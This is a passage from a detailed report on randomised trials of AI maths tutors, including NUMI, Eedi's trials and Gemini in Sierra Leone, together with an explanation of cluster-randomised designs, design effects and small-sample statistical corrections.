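The commentary, from an organisation that runs writing assessments, is enthusiastic about the study but makes a similar point about errors. The supervisors removed them, so their effect on students is unknown. At an error rate of 0.14%, a student who received 50 messages a lesson, five lessons a week, for 35 weeks a year would see about 12 mistakes a year.

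Bibi Groot of Eedi, who co-led the trial, suggested in an article carried by KION Central Coast that AI could be the "front line" tutor. Under her proposal, a person would step in when a student derails the conversation or has a misconception the AI cannot deal with. This would be cheaper than checking every message, but it would need its own trial, because a person would no longer catch the first bad reply.

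The platform also started the tutoring. When a student got a question wrong, it alerted a tutor, who opened a chat. Students could cancel the chat and get the written hint instead. In an ordinary product, a student who gets a question wrong has to ask for help, and many don't. The trial therefore estimates how useful a conversation is once it has begun, for students who have just made a known mistake. A tutor that students had to open themselves could have a much smaller effect, even if its replies were identical.

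### NUMI: the same software with and without AI

None of these experiments shows exactly what the AI contributed, because the comparison students used different materials or worked with a person. Trials of whole programmes have the same limitation. In the two-year Khanmigo trial, for example, Oreopoulos and Low tested Khan Academy's exercises and its AI tutor together. If students do better with such a package, the improvement might come entirely from the videos, exercises or instant marking.

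Oreopoulos and colleagues had a platform, NUMI, built to answer this question. It gave all students the same videos, practice problems and immediate marking. Students without the AI saw a worked solution when they made a mistake. Students with the AI could instead go through the problem with a tutor that asked smaller questions and avoided giving the answer. They could also sometimes press a button for help with the first step, which offered two possible starts, one of them a plausible mistake. Since everything else was the same, any difference between the two groups is the effect of adding the AI to ordinary practice software.

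More than 6,000 students in grades 6 to 8, at 20 schools in and around Chattanooga, Tennessee, used NUMI for one class period of about 50 minutes in March 2026. When a student logged in, the software made three separate random draws, each with even odds. These decided which of two maths topics the student would practise, whether the student would have the AI, and whether the student had to follow a mastery rule. The rule required students to watch at least a minute of the video and then get three answers in a row right before moving on. The researchers expected the AI to help more under this rule, because a student who can skip ahead after a mistake has little reason to work out what went wrong.

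This is a factorial design, in which researchers vary several things at once and independently. Half of the students under the mastery rule have the AI, and so do half of the others, so the rule cannot distort the comparison between AI and no AI. The design also shows whether the two work differently in combination. The researchers estimate

outcome = α + β₁ × AI + β₂ × mastery + β₃ × (AI × mastery)

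where AI and mastery are each 1 for students who have them and 0 for the rest. α is the average with neither, β₁ is the effect of the AI without the rule, β₂ is the effect of the rule without the AI, and β₃ is the extra effect of having both. For the number of questions that students completed in the first exercise, the estimates give these differences from students with neither:

| | Without AI | With AI |
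|---|---|---|
| Free to move on | 0 | −1.04 |
| Mastery rule | +4.62 | +1.73 |

Students given both the AI and the mastery rule completed 1.73 more questions than students given neither (4.62 for the rule alone, −1.04 for the AI alone and −1.85 for their interaction, β₃). The rule accounts for the whole increase, because the AI reduced the number of questions, by nearly three under the mastery rule. If a trial had compared only these two groups, readers might have credited the AI with getting students to practise more.

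The AI slowed students down partly because it made them deal with their mistakes. After a wrong answer, students with the AI were more likely to get the next attempt right and needed fewer attempts to recover, though recovering took longer. A good tutor might be expected to change practice in this way, but these results were measured within the software, while students had help available.

### What remained a week later

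About a week after the NUMI session, teachers gave a short in-class test without the AI, with two questions on the topic the student had practised and two on the other topic. Because the practised topic was chosen at random, a student who does better on it than on the other has probably kept something from the session. A student who does well on both may simply be good at maths.

Students with neither the AI nor the mastery rule got an average of 0.108 more questions right, out of two, on the practised topic than on the other. That is a gain of about 5 percentage points per question from a 50-minute class period of practice. Any effect of the AI has to be judged against this small gain, since an addition to the session can hardly do much more than the session itself.

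The mastery rule raised the share of students who got three answers in a row right during practice by 28.7 percentage points, but students did no better a week later. Bastani's students had GPT-4's help during practice, whereas here the gap between practice and later performance appeared even without AI, perhaps because some students reached three in a row by guessing or by getting used to one type of question. A company that reports how many students "mastered" a skill on its platform may be reporting equally temporary success.

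Without the mastery rule, the AI also made almost no difference to the later test. With the rule, students who had the AI scored about 3 percentage points higher on the question that matched the first exercise, and no higher on the corresponding question from the topic they had not practised. This pattern would be expected if the AI had helped them learn, and the researchers had preregistered the prediction that the AI and the rule would work better together. But the difference is only marginally significant and depends on a single question. On the measure that combines both exercises, the estimated extra benefit of combining the AI and the rule is 0.04 of a question, which is too imprecise to show whether there is any extra benefit.

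The first exercise deserves the most attention because nearly everyone attempted it. Slower students often ran out of time before the second, so later results mix up what students learned with how far they got. The test has a similar problem, because some students missed it and those who took it differed somewhat between the groups with and without the mastery rule. The safest reading is that one session with this AI tutor added little or nothing to decent practice software, with a hint of a benefit where the mastery rule made students keep going until they got it right. Months of use might have a larger effect, or students might tire of the tutor.

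NUMI also addresses a narrower question than the one most schools face. A school with no practice software could gain from the whole package even if the AI contributed nothing. NUMI is the most informative experiment of the group for a school that already has good software and needs to know what the AI adds.

### Contact between groups, and Eedi's second trial

When researchers randomise individual students, those with and without the AI often sit in the same room. A student with the AI can pass on a hint or show a friend the screen, and a teacher can spend the time the AI frees up on the students who lack it. This spillover usually makes a useful tutor look less effective than it is, because the comparison students get some of the benefit. It is one reason to randomise whole classes or schools instead.

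To limit contact, the NUMI researchers gave students headphones, had them work in silence, and asked teachers not to help with the maths. These precautions protect the comparison but make the lesson less typical. In Eedi's first trial, students in the hint group, who served as the comparison, could still request a tutor, so some of them may have received tutoring too.

Eedi's second trial, again with Google DeepMind, fixes several weaknesses of the first. Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), the public registration of the plan, describes a lottery among about 1,200 students in Years 8 to 10 at ten UK schools. Eedi reported a larger number at the launch, 1,525 students, and a length of 12 weeks. The unit of randomisation is the individual student, who stays in the same arm throughout:

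| Arm | Help after a wrong answer | Planned students |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard written and video material | 225 |
| 2 | AI tutor that knows the question and the likely misconception | 375 |
| 3 | The same AI tutor with the student's history and place in the curriculum | 375 |
| 4 | Human tutor without AI | 225 |

Keeping students in one arm lets the effects of many sessions accumulate, which was impossible when each session was randomised separately. The main outcome is also more demanding. Students take STAR Maths, a standardised test from the company Renaissance, at the start and the end, whereas the earlier outcome was success on a question much like the one the tutor had just discussed. The registration keeps measures of that kind as secondary outcomes.

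The researchers chose the trial's size to compare arms 2 and 3, which test whether knowing a student's history makes the AI a better tutor. They calculated a 99.2% chance of detecting a difference of 0.20 SD between those arms, but only a 58.6% chance for 0.10 SD, the median effect in Kraft's collection of education trials. The chance of detecting a difference of either size is lower for comparisons with the smaller arms, including AI against human tutors. Eedi planned to share the results in summer 2026.

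Some of the first trial's limits remain by design. A person still checks every AI message, and the chat still starts when a student gets a question wrong. Tutors also switch between arms from day to day, which prevents one arm from getting all the best tutors but lets tutors use what they learn from the AI in the sessions they teach alone. Because students are randomised individually, classmates can be in different arms.

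## Randomising whole classes or schools, and the problem of few clusters

Researchers can prevent most spillover between classmates by randomising whole classes, grades or schools, so that everyone in a group gets the tutor or nobody does. This design, called a cluster-randomised trial, loses a lot of precision because students in the same group resemble one another. A trial with 2,000 students in six schools is in many ways a trial of six units, and its result is much less certain than if the students had been randomised individually.

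### Why researchers assign groups

*Design, implementation, and inferential issues associated with clinical trials*, a review of medical trials that use patient records, gives three reasons to randomise groups, all of which apply in schools. People in different arms may be in frequent contact, any later roll-out may be to similar groups, or assigning groups may be cheaper or easier to administer.

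How teachers respond to the tutor matters as much as contact between students. If all 30 students in a class have a tutor that can explain fractions, the teacher may shorten the explanation at the board and spend the time with the five students who are furthest behind. A teacher can't easily do this when only half the class has the tutor. A trial that randomises individual students therefore misses any such change in teaching, which could add to the tutor's effect or, if the teacher leaves too much to the software, reduce it.

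Schools also tend to adopt software for whole classes or grades. Adoption brings training, a place in the timetable and often the end of some other activity. A trial that randomises schools compares those that adopt the tutor with those that do not, so its estimate includes all of these changes. It therefore measures the effect of the decision that a head teacher or ministry makes. The NUMI experiment measured something narrower because it asked teachers not to help with the maths.

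### What a class of 30 adds

Students in the same class have the same teacher, often live in the same area, and may be in that class because of their earlier marks. Part of the variation in scores therefore lies between classes, and the rest lies between students within a class. If the variances of the two parts are σ²_B and σ²_W, the intraclass correlation is the share that lies between classes:

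ρ = σ²_B ÷ (σ²_B + σ²_W)

The intraclass correlation, ρ, ranges from 0, when classmates' scores are no more alike than those of students in different classes, to 1, when everyone in a class has the same score and testing a second student adds no information.

The loss of precision follows from the average score of one class of m students. Call the total variance σ². If the scores were unrelated, the variance of their average would be σ²/m. But any two classmates share the class's part of their scores, so each pair has a covariance of ρσ². The average contains m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, all divided by m²:

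variance of the class average = [mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²] ÷ m² = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The last factor, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is the design effect. The same factor applies to an average over many classes if the classes are the same size and independent of one another.

A trial with 48 classes of 30 students and ρ = 0.15 has a design effect of 1 + 29 × 0.15 = 5.35, so its 1,440 students provide as much information as 1,440 ÷ 5.35, or about 269, unrelated students. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically differs from the true value by chance, is √5.35, or about 2.3, times as large as it would be for 1,440 unrelated students. An analyst who treated the students as unrelated would report a significant effect in about 40% of trials of a useless tutor, instead of the intended 5%.

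Adding students to each class provides little extra information. With 60 students in each of the 48 classes, the trial would have twice as many students but only as much information as 292 independent students would provide. That figure could never pass 48 ÷ 0.15 = 320, however large the classes became. Doubling the number of classes to 96, each of the original size, would double the information, to 538.

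These results depend heavily on ρ. Hedges and Hedberg, in *Intraclass Correlation Values for Planning Group Randomized Trials in Education*, estimated ρ for whole schools from national surveys of US students. They recommend planning on roughly 0.15 to 0.25, which is higher than the 0.05 to 0.15 researchers had sometimes assumed. Schools within one district may differ less, because the national figures include differences between districts and states. Among the lower-attaining half of schools, ρ for maths was only about 0.05 to 0.08 in grades 5 to 7. The correlation can be higher for classes than for schools, especially where schools group students by attainment.

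### Schools, grades or classrooms

The larger the unit, the less the tutor's influence can leak into the comparison group, but the fewer units there are to draw. Suppose that 12 schools have four classes of 30 students each. Suppose also that 10% of the variation in scores lies between schools, 5% between classes in the same school, and 85% between students in the same class. If the researchers give the tutor to six whole schools, the variance of the difference between the arms is

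4 × (0.10 ÷ 12 + 0.05 ÷ 48 + 0.85 ÷ 1,440) = 0.040

and the standard error is √0.040, or 0.20 SD. If they give it to two classes in every school instead, differences between schools cancel out, the first term disappears, and the standard error falls to 0.08 SD. Matching that precision by assigning whole schools would take about 73 schools.

Adding more classes does not remove the bias from spillover, however. If the tutor's true effect is 0.10 SD and the comparison classes pick up a quarter of the benefit, the trial's estimate will average 0.075 SD. Randomising classes may still be the better choice in a trial of 12 schools, because an estimate that is somewhat too low but has a standard error of 0.08 is more useful than an unbiased one with a standard error of 0.20. The case for randomising schools is much stronger with 100 schools.

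*Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning* (Khawar, Ogando Portela and Valdes Aspillaga, 2026) is the registered plan for a trial in Sierra Leone that assigns whole classes. Half the classes use Google's AI tutor in about half of their maths lessons, and the rest have ordinary lessons. The same teachers take both kinds of class, so differences in teachers' ability cannot explain the result. But all the teachers receive training in the tool, and a teacher who sees it break a problem into useful steps can do the same in the comparison class. Assigning teachers instead, with all of a teacher's classes in the same arm, would prevent this but leave fewer units to assign.

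Oreopoulos and Low randomised grades within schools for the Khanmigo trial in Tennessee, assigning one or two of the three grades in each school to the tutor. Treated and untreated grades had the same head teacher and school environment, and in most schools no teacher led remedial maths in both, which limited spillover. But each school has few grades to randomise, and the analysis has to allow for differences between them. Staff can also break the random assignment by moving students across grades, and the researchers excluded one school for this reason.

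### The smallest effect a trial can detect

Before a trial starts, researchers usually calculate the smallest effect it could reliably detect. They rely on the p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the tutor had no effect. By convention, a result is statistically significant if p is below 0.05, and an effect is detectable if 80% of such trials would find a significant result. For k clusters of m students, half of them with the tutor:

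smallest detectable effect ≈ M × √{(4 ÷ k) × [bρ + w(1 − ρ) ÷ m]}

M is about 2.8 in a large trial (1.96 for the significance test plus 0.84 for 80% power) and nearly 3 with 20 clusters. A baseline test, taken before students use the tutor, can help by reducing b and w, the shares of the variance between and within clusters that students' earlier scores leave unexplained. Without a baseline test, both equal 1, and the part in square brackets is the design effect divided by m.

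A trial might have 20 schools with 60 eighth-graders each. Hedges and Hedberg's surveys give ρ = 0.185, b = 0.178 and w = 0.347 for eighth-grade maths, with the previous year's maths test as the baseline.

Without a baseline test: 2.96 × √[0.2 × (0.185 + 0.815 ÷ 60)] = 2.96 × 0.199 = 0.59 SD

With one: 2.97 × √[0.2 × (0.178 × 0.185 + 0.347 × 0.815 ÷ 60)] = 2.97 × 0.087 = 0.26 SD

The same calculation for larger trials gives:

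| Schools | Students | Detectable effect without a baseline test | Detectable effect with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,200 | 0.59 SD | 0.26 SD |
| 60 | 3,600 | 0.33 SD | 0.14 SD |
| 120 | 7,200 | 0.23 SD | 0.10 SD |

Hedges and Hedberg's published figures for 20 and 60 schools agree with these to within 0.01. Detecting 0.10 SD, the median effect in Kraft's collection of education trials, therefore takes about 120 schools even with a good baseline test, and more than 600 without one. A trial that randomised individual students would need about 3,100 students with no baseline test. In fifth-grade maths, where earlier scores explain less of the difference between schools, randomising schools takes about 270 of them with the baseline test.

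A baseline test helps mainly because it accounts for differences between schools. Hedges and Hedberg give the example of a first-grade reading trial with 20 schools and a true effect of 0.25 SD. Without earlier scores, the trial has a 17% chance of a significant result. Adjusting only for differences between students in the same school raises this to 18%, adjusting only for schools' average scores raises it to 43%, and doing both raises it to 55%. Researchers who cannot test every student in advance can still get much of the benefit by using schools' past averages.

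All these calculations assume equal-sized arms and clusters and no dropout. They also assume that the trial's schools resemble those in the surveys, most of which date from the late 1980s and 1990s. In the lower-attaining half of schools, the intraclass correlation is smaller, but earlier scores also predict later ones less well. A trial of 20 such schools could detect an effect of 0.42 SD in eighth-grade maths without a baseline test and 0.32 SD with one.

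Khawar and colleagues planned for 48 classes of 30 students, assumed a ρ of 0.07 after adjustment, and registered a smallest detectable effect of 0.257 SD. The formula gives the same figure with M = 2.80, the value for a very large trial, and 0.263 with M = 2.86, the correct value for 48 clusters. The registration lists an expected sample of about 2,000 students, not the 1,440 in the calculation, but at M = 2.80 the extra 560 would only lower the smallest detectable effect to about 0.25. The trial could therefore easily miss an effect of 0.20 SD, which Kraft calls large.

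### What goes wrong with few clusters

Having few clusters lowers a trial's power, which researchers can see in advance, but it also distorts the results the trial does produce. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch, 2026) points out that random assignment balances the groups only in expectation. With six schools of 60 eighth-graders, the typical gap between the two groups of three is 0.36 SD before anyone uses the tutor. Adjusting for the previous year's scores reduces the gap to 0.16 SD, which is still larger than most effects of educational software.

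Checks for this imbalance can mislead if they treat students as the units when whole groups were randomised. In the Khanmigo trial's first term, a test that weighted students equally found a significant difference between the arms in students' characteristics (p = 0.03). A test that compared whole grades, the units in the lottery, found no significant difference (p = 0.57). Oreopoulos and Low attribute the first result to a few large grades. The second result shows that the lottery could easily have produced an imbalance this large, though it does not prove that the arms were alike.

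Standard errors also tend to be too small when there are few clusters. The usual remedy for clustering is a cluster-robust standard error, which allows students' unexplained differences to be correlated within a cluster in any pattern. It is calculated from how much the clusters' totals vary. Six clusters give only six totals, and fitting the model to the same data makes them vary less, so the estimate is unstable and usually too low. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, note that the method also tends to be unreliable when cluster sizes vary a lot, particularly if a few are unusually large. One big school among small ones can make it unreliable even in a trial with a reasonable number of schools.

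If the standard error is too small, a chance difference looks significant. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2007), in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*, measured how often this happens in simulated data with a known true value. They ran 1,000 simulations for each number of clusters, with 30 observations per cluster, and counted how often each method wrongly rejected the true value, which a sound method does 5% of the time.

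| Method | 5 clusters | 10 clusters | 20 clusters | 30 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring clusters | 42.6% | 47.9% | 49.0% | 47.2% |
| Cluster-robust standard errors | 19.5% | 13.2% | 9.3% | 6.9% |
| The same, with a jackknife correction | 8.8% | 8.4% | 7.2% | 5.7% |
| Wild cluster bootstrap | 5.4% | 6.2% | 4.5% | 4.5% |

Members of these artificial clusters were more alike than pupils in most schools, with half of the unexplained variation being between clusters. But the variable under test differed among members of a cluster, whereas a trial that randomises whole clusters gives an AI tutor to everyone in a cluster or to no one. When the researchers made the variable constant within each of ten clusters, the error rate of ordinary cluster-robust standard errors rose to 18.3%.

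Choosing the wrong clusters can be worse than having few. If researchers randomise six schools containing 48 classes, the trial has six clusters, and treating the classes as independent brings back most of the error that clustering is meant to correct. Testing the same schools every term does not create new clusters either. Cameron and colleagues measured the effect of this mistake using real wage data from ten US states and an invented policy that had no effect. The policy appeared statistically significant 44% of the time when they treated each state in each year as a separate cluster, and 10% of the time when they treated each state as one cluster.

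When a small trial detects a real effect, it tends to exaggerate its size. In the example of 20 schools with a baseline test, the standard error is 0.087 SD, so an estimate has to reach about 0.18 SD to be significant. If the true effect is 0.10 SD, only about one trial in five will produce such an estimate, and those estimates will average around 0.22 SD, more than double the true effect. A reader who sees only the significant trials will therefore overestimate how much the tutor helps. This probably explains part of Kraft's finding that smaller trials report larger effects.

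### Stricter thresholds and larger standard errors

The simplest remedy is to require a larger difference before calling it significant. In a large trial, an estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. That threshold comes from the normal distribution and assumes the standard error is known. With few clusters, the standard error is only a rough estimate, and Student's t distribution allows for this. If researchers average the scores in each of six schools and compare three of the averages with the other three, the threshold is 2.78. For 20 schools it is 2.10, and for 48 it is 2.01.

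Analysing cluster averages is a good option in a small trial. Hedges and Hedberg note that it gives exact tests when the clusters are of equal size, though it may have less power than other approaches. The more common analysis uses individual students' data, with cluster-robust standard errors and a t threshold. In Cameron and colleagues' simulations with ten clusters, switching to the t threshold only reduced false positives from 12.9% to 8.2%.

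The remaining error comes mainly from the standard error, which researchers can correct directly. One method, the jackknife, re-estimates the tutor's effect with each cluster left out in turn. If dropping a single school changes the estimate a lot, the estimate is uncertain. For G clusters, the variance is (G − 1)/G times the sum of the squared changes. With ten clusters, the jackknife and the t threshold together reduced the false positive rate to 5.4%. MacKinnon and colleagues report that the jackknife usually gives the most reliable tests of the three standard versions, though it is sometimes too cautious.

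Many trials instead use mixed-effects models, which estimate the variation between clusters. These models also need small-sample corrections. *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials* reports simulations in which uncorrected models gave too many false positives with as many as 70 clusters, while corrected ones had the right error rate in every scenario. Nugent and Kleinman (2021) likewise warn in *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* that the standard tests for these models can have the wrong error rate in trials of common sizes. Unless a trial has a great many clusters, a statement that the analysis "accounted for clustering" is therefore not enough to show that its error rate is right.

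### The wild cluster bootstrap

A bootstrap replaces the theoretical threshold with one that researchers build from their own data. The version that did best in the table works like this:

1. Estimate the tutor's effect and divide it by its cluster-robust standard error. Call the result t.
2. Fit the model again on the assumption that the tutor has no effect, and record how far each student's score is from the model's prediction.
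3. Toss a coin for each cluster. On heads, keep all of its students' deviations as they are. On tails, reverse the sign of every one of them, so that a student who was 4 points above the prediction is now 4 points below it.
4. Add the deviations back to the predictions to make an artificial set of scores, and calculate t for these.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, say 999. The p-value is the share of artificial t values that are at least as far from zero as the real one.

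Reversing a whole cluster at once preserves the similarity between its students. The artificial data therefore show how large t can become by chance in a trial with these clusters when the tutor has no effect. If the standard error tends to be too small, it will also be too small in the artificial data, and the threshold will rise to compensate.

MacKinnon and colleagues recommend using this method routinely alongside conventional ones. It can fail when very few clusters receive the treatment, even if the comparison group has many. Six clusters also allow only 2⁶ = 64 patterns of coin tosses, however many times the computer repeats them. *Randomization Inference* (2024) cautions that, with a small, fixed number of clusters, the proof that the method works appears to need rather restrictive conditions on how similar the clusters are in their measured characteristics. A trial of one large city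 school and several small rural ones might not meet them.

### Randomisation inference

Randomisation inference calculates a p-value from the lottery that decided which schools got the tutor. If the tutor had no effect on anybody, every school would have had the same results whichever schools got it, so researchers can work out what the trial would have found under every other possible draw. The p-value is the share of all possible draws that give a difference at least as large as the real one. Researchers don't have to assume that the data follow a bell curve or that ρ has a particular value.

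Say that three of six schools get the tutor and their students gain 9, 8 and 7 points, while the other three schools gain 4, 3 and 2. The difference in averages is 8 − 3 = 5 points, and every school with the tutor did better than every school without it. The number of ways to choose three schools from six is

(6 × 5 × 4) ÷ (3 × 2 × 1) = 20

Of the 20 possible draws, only the real one gives a difference of +5, and only its reverse, in which the other three schools have the tutor, gives −5. A two-sided test counts both, since the tutor could have done harm, so p = 2 ÷ 20 = 0.10. This is the lowest p-value the test can give with three schools in each group, and it is still not significant at 5%. If the schools with the tutor had gained 90, 80 and 70 points, p would still be 0.10.

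If three of six schools are assigned to the tutor, there are 20 possible draws, and the smallest p-value a two-sided randomisation test can give is 2 ÷ 20, or 0.10. With four of eight schools there are 70 draws and the minimum is 2 ÷ 70, or 0.029. With five of ten it is 2 ÷ 252, or 0.008. A trial with three schools in each arm therefore cannot produce a significant result at the 0.05 level from this test, and researchers know that before they begin. Other methods can give a smaller p-value for the same six schools, but only by assuming more, for example that school averages follow a bell curve, which six schools are too few to check.

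Researchers can use the same idea to test other methods. They take scores from before the schools had the tutor, invent assignments at random, and see how often their planned analysis finds an "effect". MacKinnon and colleagues call these placebo regressions. If far more than 5% are significant, the planned analysis is unsound for those schools.

### Pairing, stratification and preregistration

Researchers can also reduce the risk of an unlucky draw when they assign schools or classes. In a paired design, they match schools with similar past results and randomly assign one school in each pair to the intervention. Lowe and colleagues use data from one such trial, of the Cognitive Tutor Algebra curriculum, which predates AI tutors built on language models. Stratification does the same with groups larger than pairs. In Sierra Leone, Khawar and colleagues randomise classes separately within each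 combination of school and grade, so neither arm can end up with most of the classes from the best school.

Well-matched pairs make the estimate more precise, but pairing also reduces the degrees of freedom and the number of possible assignments. With 20 schools in ten pairs, the t threshold for an analysis of the pairs is 2.26 instead of 2.10, which is a small loss if past scores predict later ones as well as they usually do. The loss is severe with six schools, because three pairs allow only 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible assignments, and the smallest two-sided p-value from randomisation inference rises from 0.10 to 0.25. A school that withdraws also leaves its partner without a match.

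Preregistration limits the choices researchers can make after seeing the results. In a trial with few clusters, the estimate can change a great deal when researchers drop one school, add a background variable or switch tests, and even an honest researcher could find a good reason for whichever version looks best. A public plan that names the outcome, the unit of assignment, the exclusion rules and the method of analysis removes most of that freedom and makes later changes visible. Oreopoulos and Low registered a plan to exclude one school, which had no working remedial programme, in the second year only. They excluded it from both years instead, and they report the change and the reason for it.

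The public registry entry for the Sierra Leone trial gives the main outcome, the number of classes and the detectable effect, but not the analysis plan. Readers can therefore check whether the researchers changed the main outcome, but not which of the methods above they intended to use.

### What no correction repairs

All the statistical remedies keep researchers from overstating how certain a trial's result is, but they do not move the estimate closer to the truth. If the three schools with the tutor also happened to get better maths teachers that year, a corrected analysis will have a wider margin of error around the same misleading estimate. With only one school using the tutor and one without it, researchers cannot calculate a margin at all, because they cannot separate the effect of the tutor from any other difference between the two schools.

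A better test also cannot correct for spillover, or for parents who move their children into the classes that have the tutor. If struggling students leave the trial more often in one arm than in the other, random assignment no longer guarantees a fair comparison among those who remain. Researchers have to prevent these problems, or at least record them, while the trial is running. Even with plenty of clusters, a trial confined to volunteer schools in one district is weak evidence about schools that would adopt the tutor reluctantly.

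A very small trial, correctly analysed, will usually not produce a significant result, and readers may take this as evidence that the tutor does not work. In a trial of six schools with 60 eighth-graders each and a baseline test, the 95% confidence interval extends about half a standard deviation either side of the estimate. With an estimate of zero, the tutor could therefore be doing great harm or be more effective than most human tutoring.

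## School and university trials lasting one term or less

Several research teams have tested AI tutors in ordinary courses for up to a term, with conflicting results. Maths classes in Sierra Leone that used Google's Gemini gained about a quarter of a standard deviation. At the University of Maryland, students whose instructors could offer an AI assistant got lower grades than students whose instructors could not. The trials differ in what the comparison students did, how involved the teacher was with the AI, and how the researchers measured learning. Most also randomised so few classes or instructors that chance could explain much of the results.

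### Gemini in maths lessons in Sierra Leone

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports the results of the trial that Khawar and colleagues had registered. The trial ran from October to December 2025 in 12 government-supported junior secondary schools in Port Loko District, with 1,763 students aged 13 or over in 48 maths classrooms. Within each school and grade, a lottery assigned about half the classrooms to use Guided Learning, a mode of the Gemini chatbot that mostly asks questions instead of supplying answers. The others had ordinary lessons.

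Teachers planned and led the lessons with Gemini. They were to use it in two of the four weekly maths periods for eight weeks, a total of 12 hours. The teacher introduced the topic, and students then worked in pairs on a shared tablet or computer, starting from prompts the teacher had written. One student typed while the other took notes, and the next time they swapped. The lesson ended with a class discussion. All the teachers had the same five or six hours of training, because it took place before the lottery.

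A separate firm, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and ran the maths tests, and scored them without knowing which classes had used Gemini. Half the questions covered that term's topics, and the rest covered broader material, some of it from earlier grades.

The intent-to-treat effect was 0.258 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.027 to 0.488 (p = 0.029). That would move a student from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The estimate depends somewhat on how the analysis uses the first test:

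| Analysis | Students | Effect (SD) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment for earlier scores | 1,637 | 0.216 | 0.137 |
| Adjusted for earlier maths and reading scores | 1,423 | 0.258 | 0.115 |
| Change between the two tests | 1,423 | 0.317 | 0.146 |

The classes with Gemini started about 0.17 SD behind the others, so adjusting for scores on the first test raises the estimate. Without that adjustment, the effect is not significant.

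*Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026), Google's announcement, converts the effect into 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress within eight weeks. RAND's objection to such conversions applies here. Average scores in the trial's comparison classes rose by only 0.007 SD over the term, so the effect would equal 37 terms of school if measured against those classes' progress.

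### Which students gained

Students who started with stronger maths gained more from Gemini. For each additional SD on the first test, the effect was 0.195 SD larger (95% interval 0.074 to 0.315). A student 1 SD above the average would therefore gain about 0.45 SD, and a student 1 SD below it about 0.06 SD.

Difficulty with reading may be part of the reason. Eleven teachers said in focus groups that students' difficulties with reading and writing got in the way, and three complained that Gemini's replies were too long. Scores on a separate English reading test did not predict who benefited, which is some evidence against this explanation. Nine teachers described pairing a strong student with a weak one, so the stronger partner may have done most of the thinking. Google and Fab AI could not check this because students shared devices and the researchers could not match conversations to individual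 test scores.

The difference between grades was larger still, with an estimated effect of −0.08 SD in grade 7 and +0.35 SD in grade 8, so eighth-graders account for the whole average gain. Google's announcement says that stronger students benefited most but leaves out the results by grade. These two patterns may be the same, because both grades took the same tests and eighth-graders presumably started with higher scores.

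### How certain the Sierra Leone result is

The registered plan implied a standard error of about 0.09 SD, but the actual standard error was 0.115 SD. At that size, only an estimate above 0.23 SD could be statistically significant, so any significant gain was bound to look large.

The statistical appendix raises a more serious doubt. The model fits a separate average for each combination of school and grade and clusters the standard errors by classroom. This accounts for fixed differences between schools and for similarities between classmates. But 12 schools with two grades each give at most 24 combinations for 48 classrooms, so many combinations probably contain only two or three classes.

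Suppose a block has two classes, one with Gemini and one without, and the gap between them is 0.50 SD. If the average gap across the trial is 0.26 SD, the block differs from the average by 0.24 SD. Because the statistical model has fitted the block's own average, it splits this deviation into 0.12 for each class, and clustering by classroom treats the two halves as independent. Their squares add up to 2 × 0.12² = 0.029, half the correct figure of 0.24² = 0.058.

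If every block were a pair, the standard error should therefore be √2 times as large, or 0.163, and p would be about 0.13. With three classes in every block, p would be about 0.08. These calculations assume ordinary cluster-robust standard errors, which match the published interval. The notes to the results mention no correction for the understated standard error. Clustering by block or school would have avoided the problem, but with only 12 schools it would have required small-sample methods.

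The grade 7 result appears to have the same problem. Its standard error, based on 16 classrooms, is 0.037 SD. If grade 7 had a proportional share of the students, about 470, differences between individual students would produce a standard error of about 0.07 even if the classes were otherwise identical. The appendix marks the grade 7 loss as statistically significant, but the result does not show that Gemini harmed seventh-graders.

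Shared teachers add further uncertainty. Many taught both Gemini and comparison classes, as planned, but some taught only Gemini classes and others only comparison classes. When a teacher had two classes in the same arm, that teacher's strengths and weaknesses affected both, but clustering by classroom treats the classes as unrelated. The standard errors also do not account for Gemini working better in some schools than in others, so the interval is a better guide to the effect in these 12 schools than in other schools.

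Missing students are a much smaller problem. Of the 1,547 students who took the first test, 1,423 also took the second. According to the trial's final entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2026), dropping out was not related to treatment. The report's own analysis shows a small but significant difference, as 93.3% of students in the Gemini classes stayed, compared with 90.7% in the others. To produce the whole effect, the extra students who stayed would have had to score more than 9 standard deviations above their classmates.

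The best single estimate of the effect is still a quarter of a standard deviation, but the evidence that the effect is above zero is weaker than the published p-value suggests.

### The monitors and the comparison classes

Each school had a field monitor from EducAid, a charity that runs schools in Sierra Leone, for the whole trial. Monitors charged the devices, fixed technical problems, and recorded cancelled lessons and absent teachers. Nine teachers complained of losing the internet or electricity, and one said the connection usually stayed down until the monitor stepped in. The trial therefore measured Gemini with on-site technical support, and a ministry that paid only for tablets and a connection should expect fewer lessons to run as planned, and probably a smaller effect.

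The monitors also watched for spillover and reported only two incidents. In both, a comparison student sat in on part of a lesson with Gemini. The focus groups suggest there was more spillover. Thirteen teachers said they used Gemini to prepare lessons, despite instructions to use it only in the designated lessons. A teacher of a comparison class described constantly consulting the colleague who taught with Gemini, and also gave the class extra lessons outside school hours so that it would not fall behind. All of this would make the measured effect smaller than the true one.

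### An AI assistant at the University of Maryland

The University of Maryland built a Virtual Study Assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It answers questions using materials an instructor has selected on the course website. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that the provost, Jennifer King Rice, asked for a study before the university gave the assistant to all 40,000 students.

In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues report a trial with 30 instructors and 2,379 undergraduates in the autumn semester of 2025. They grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses and randomly chose 15 to receive the AI tutor. Students could choose whether to use it.

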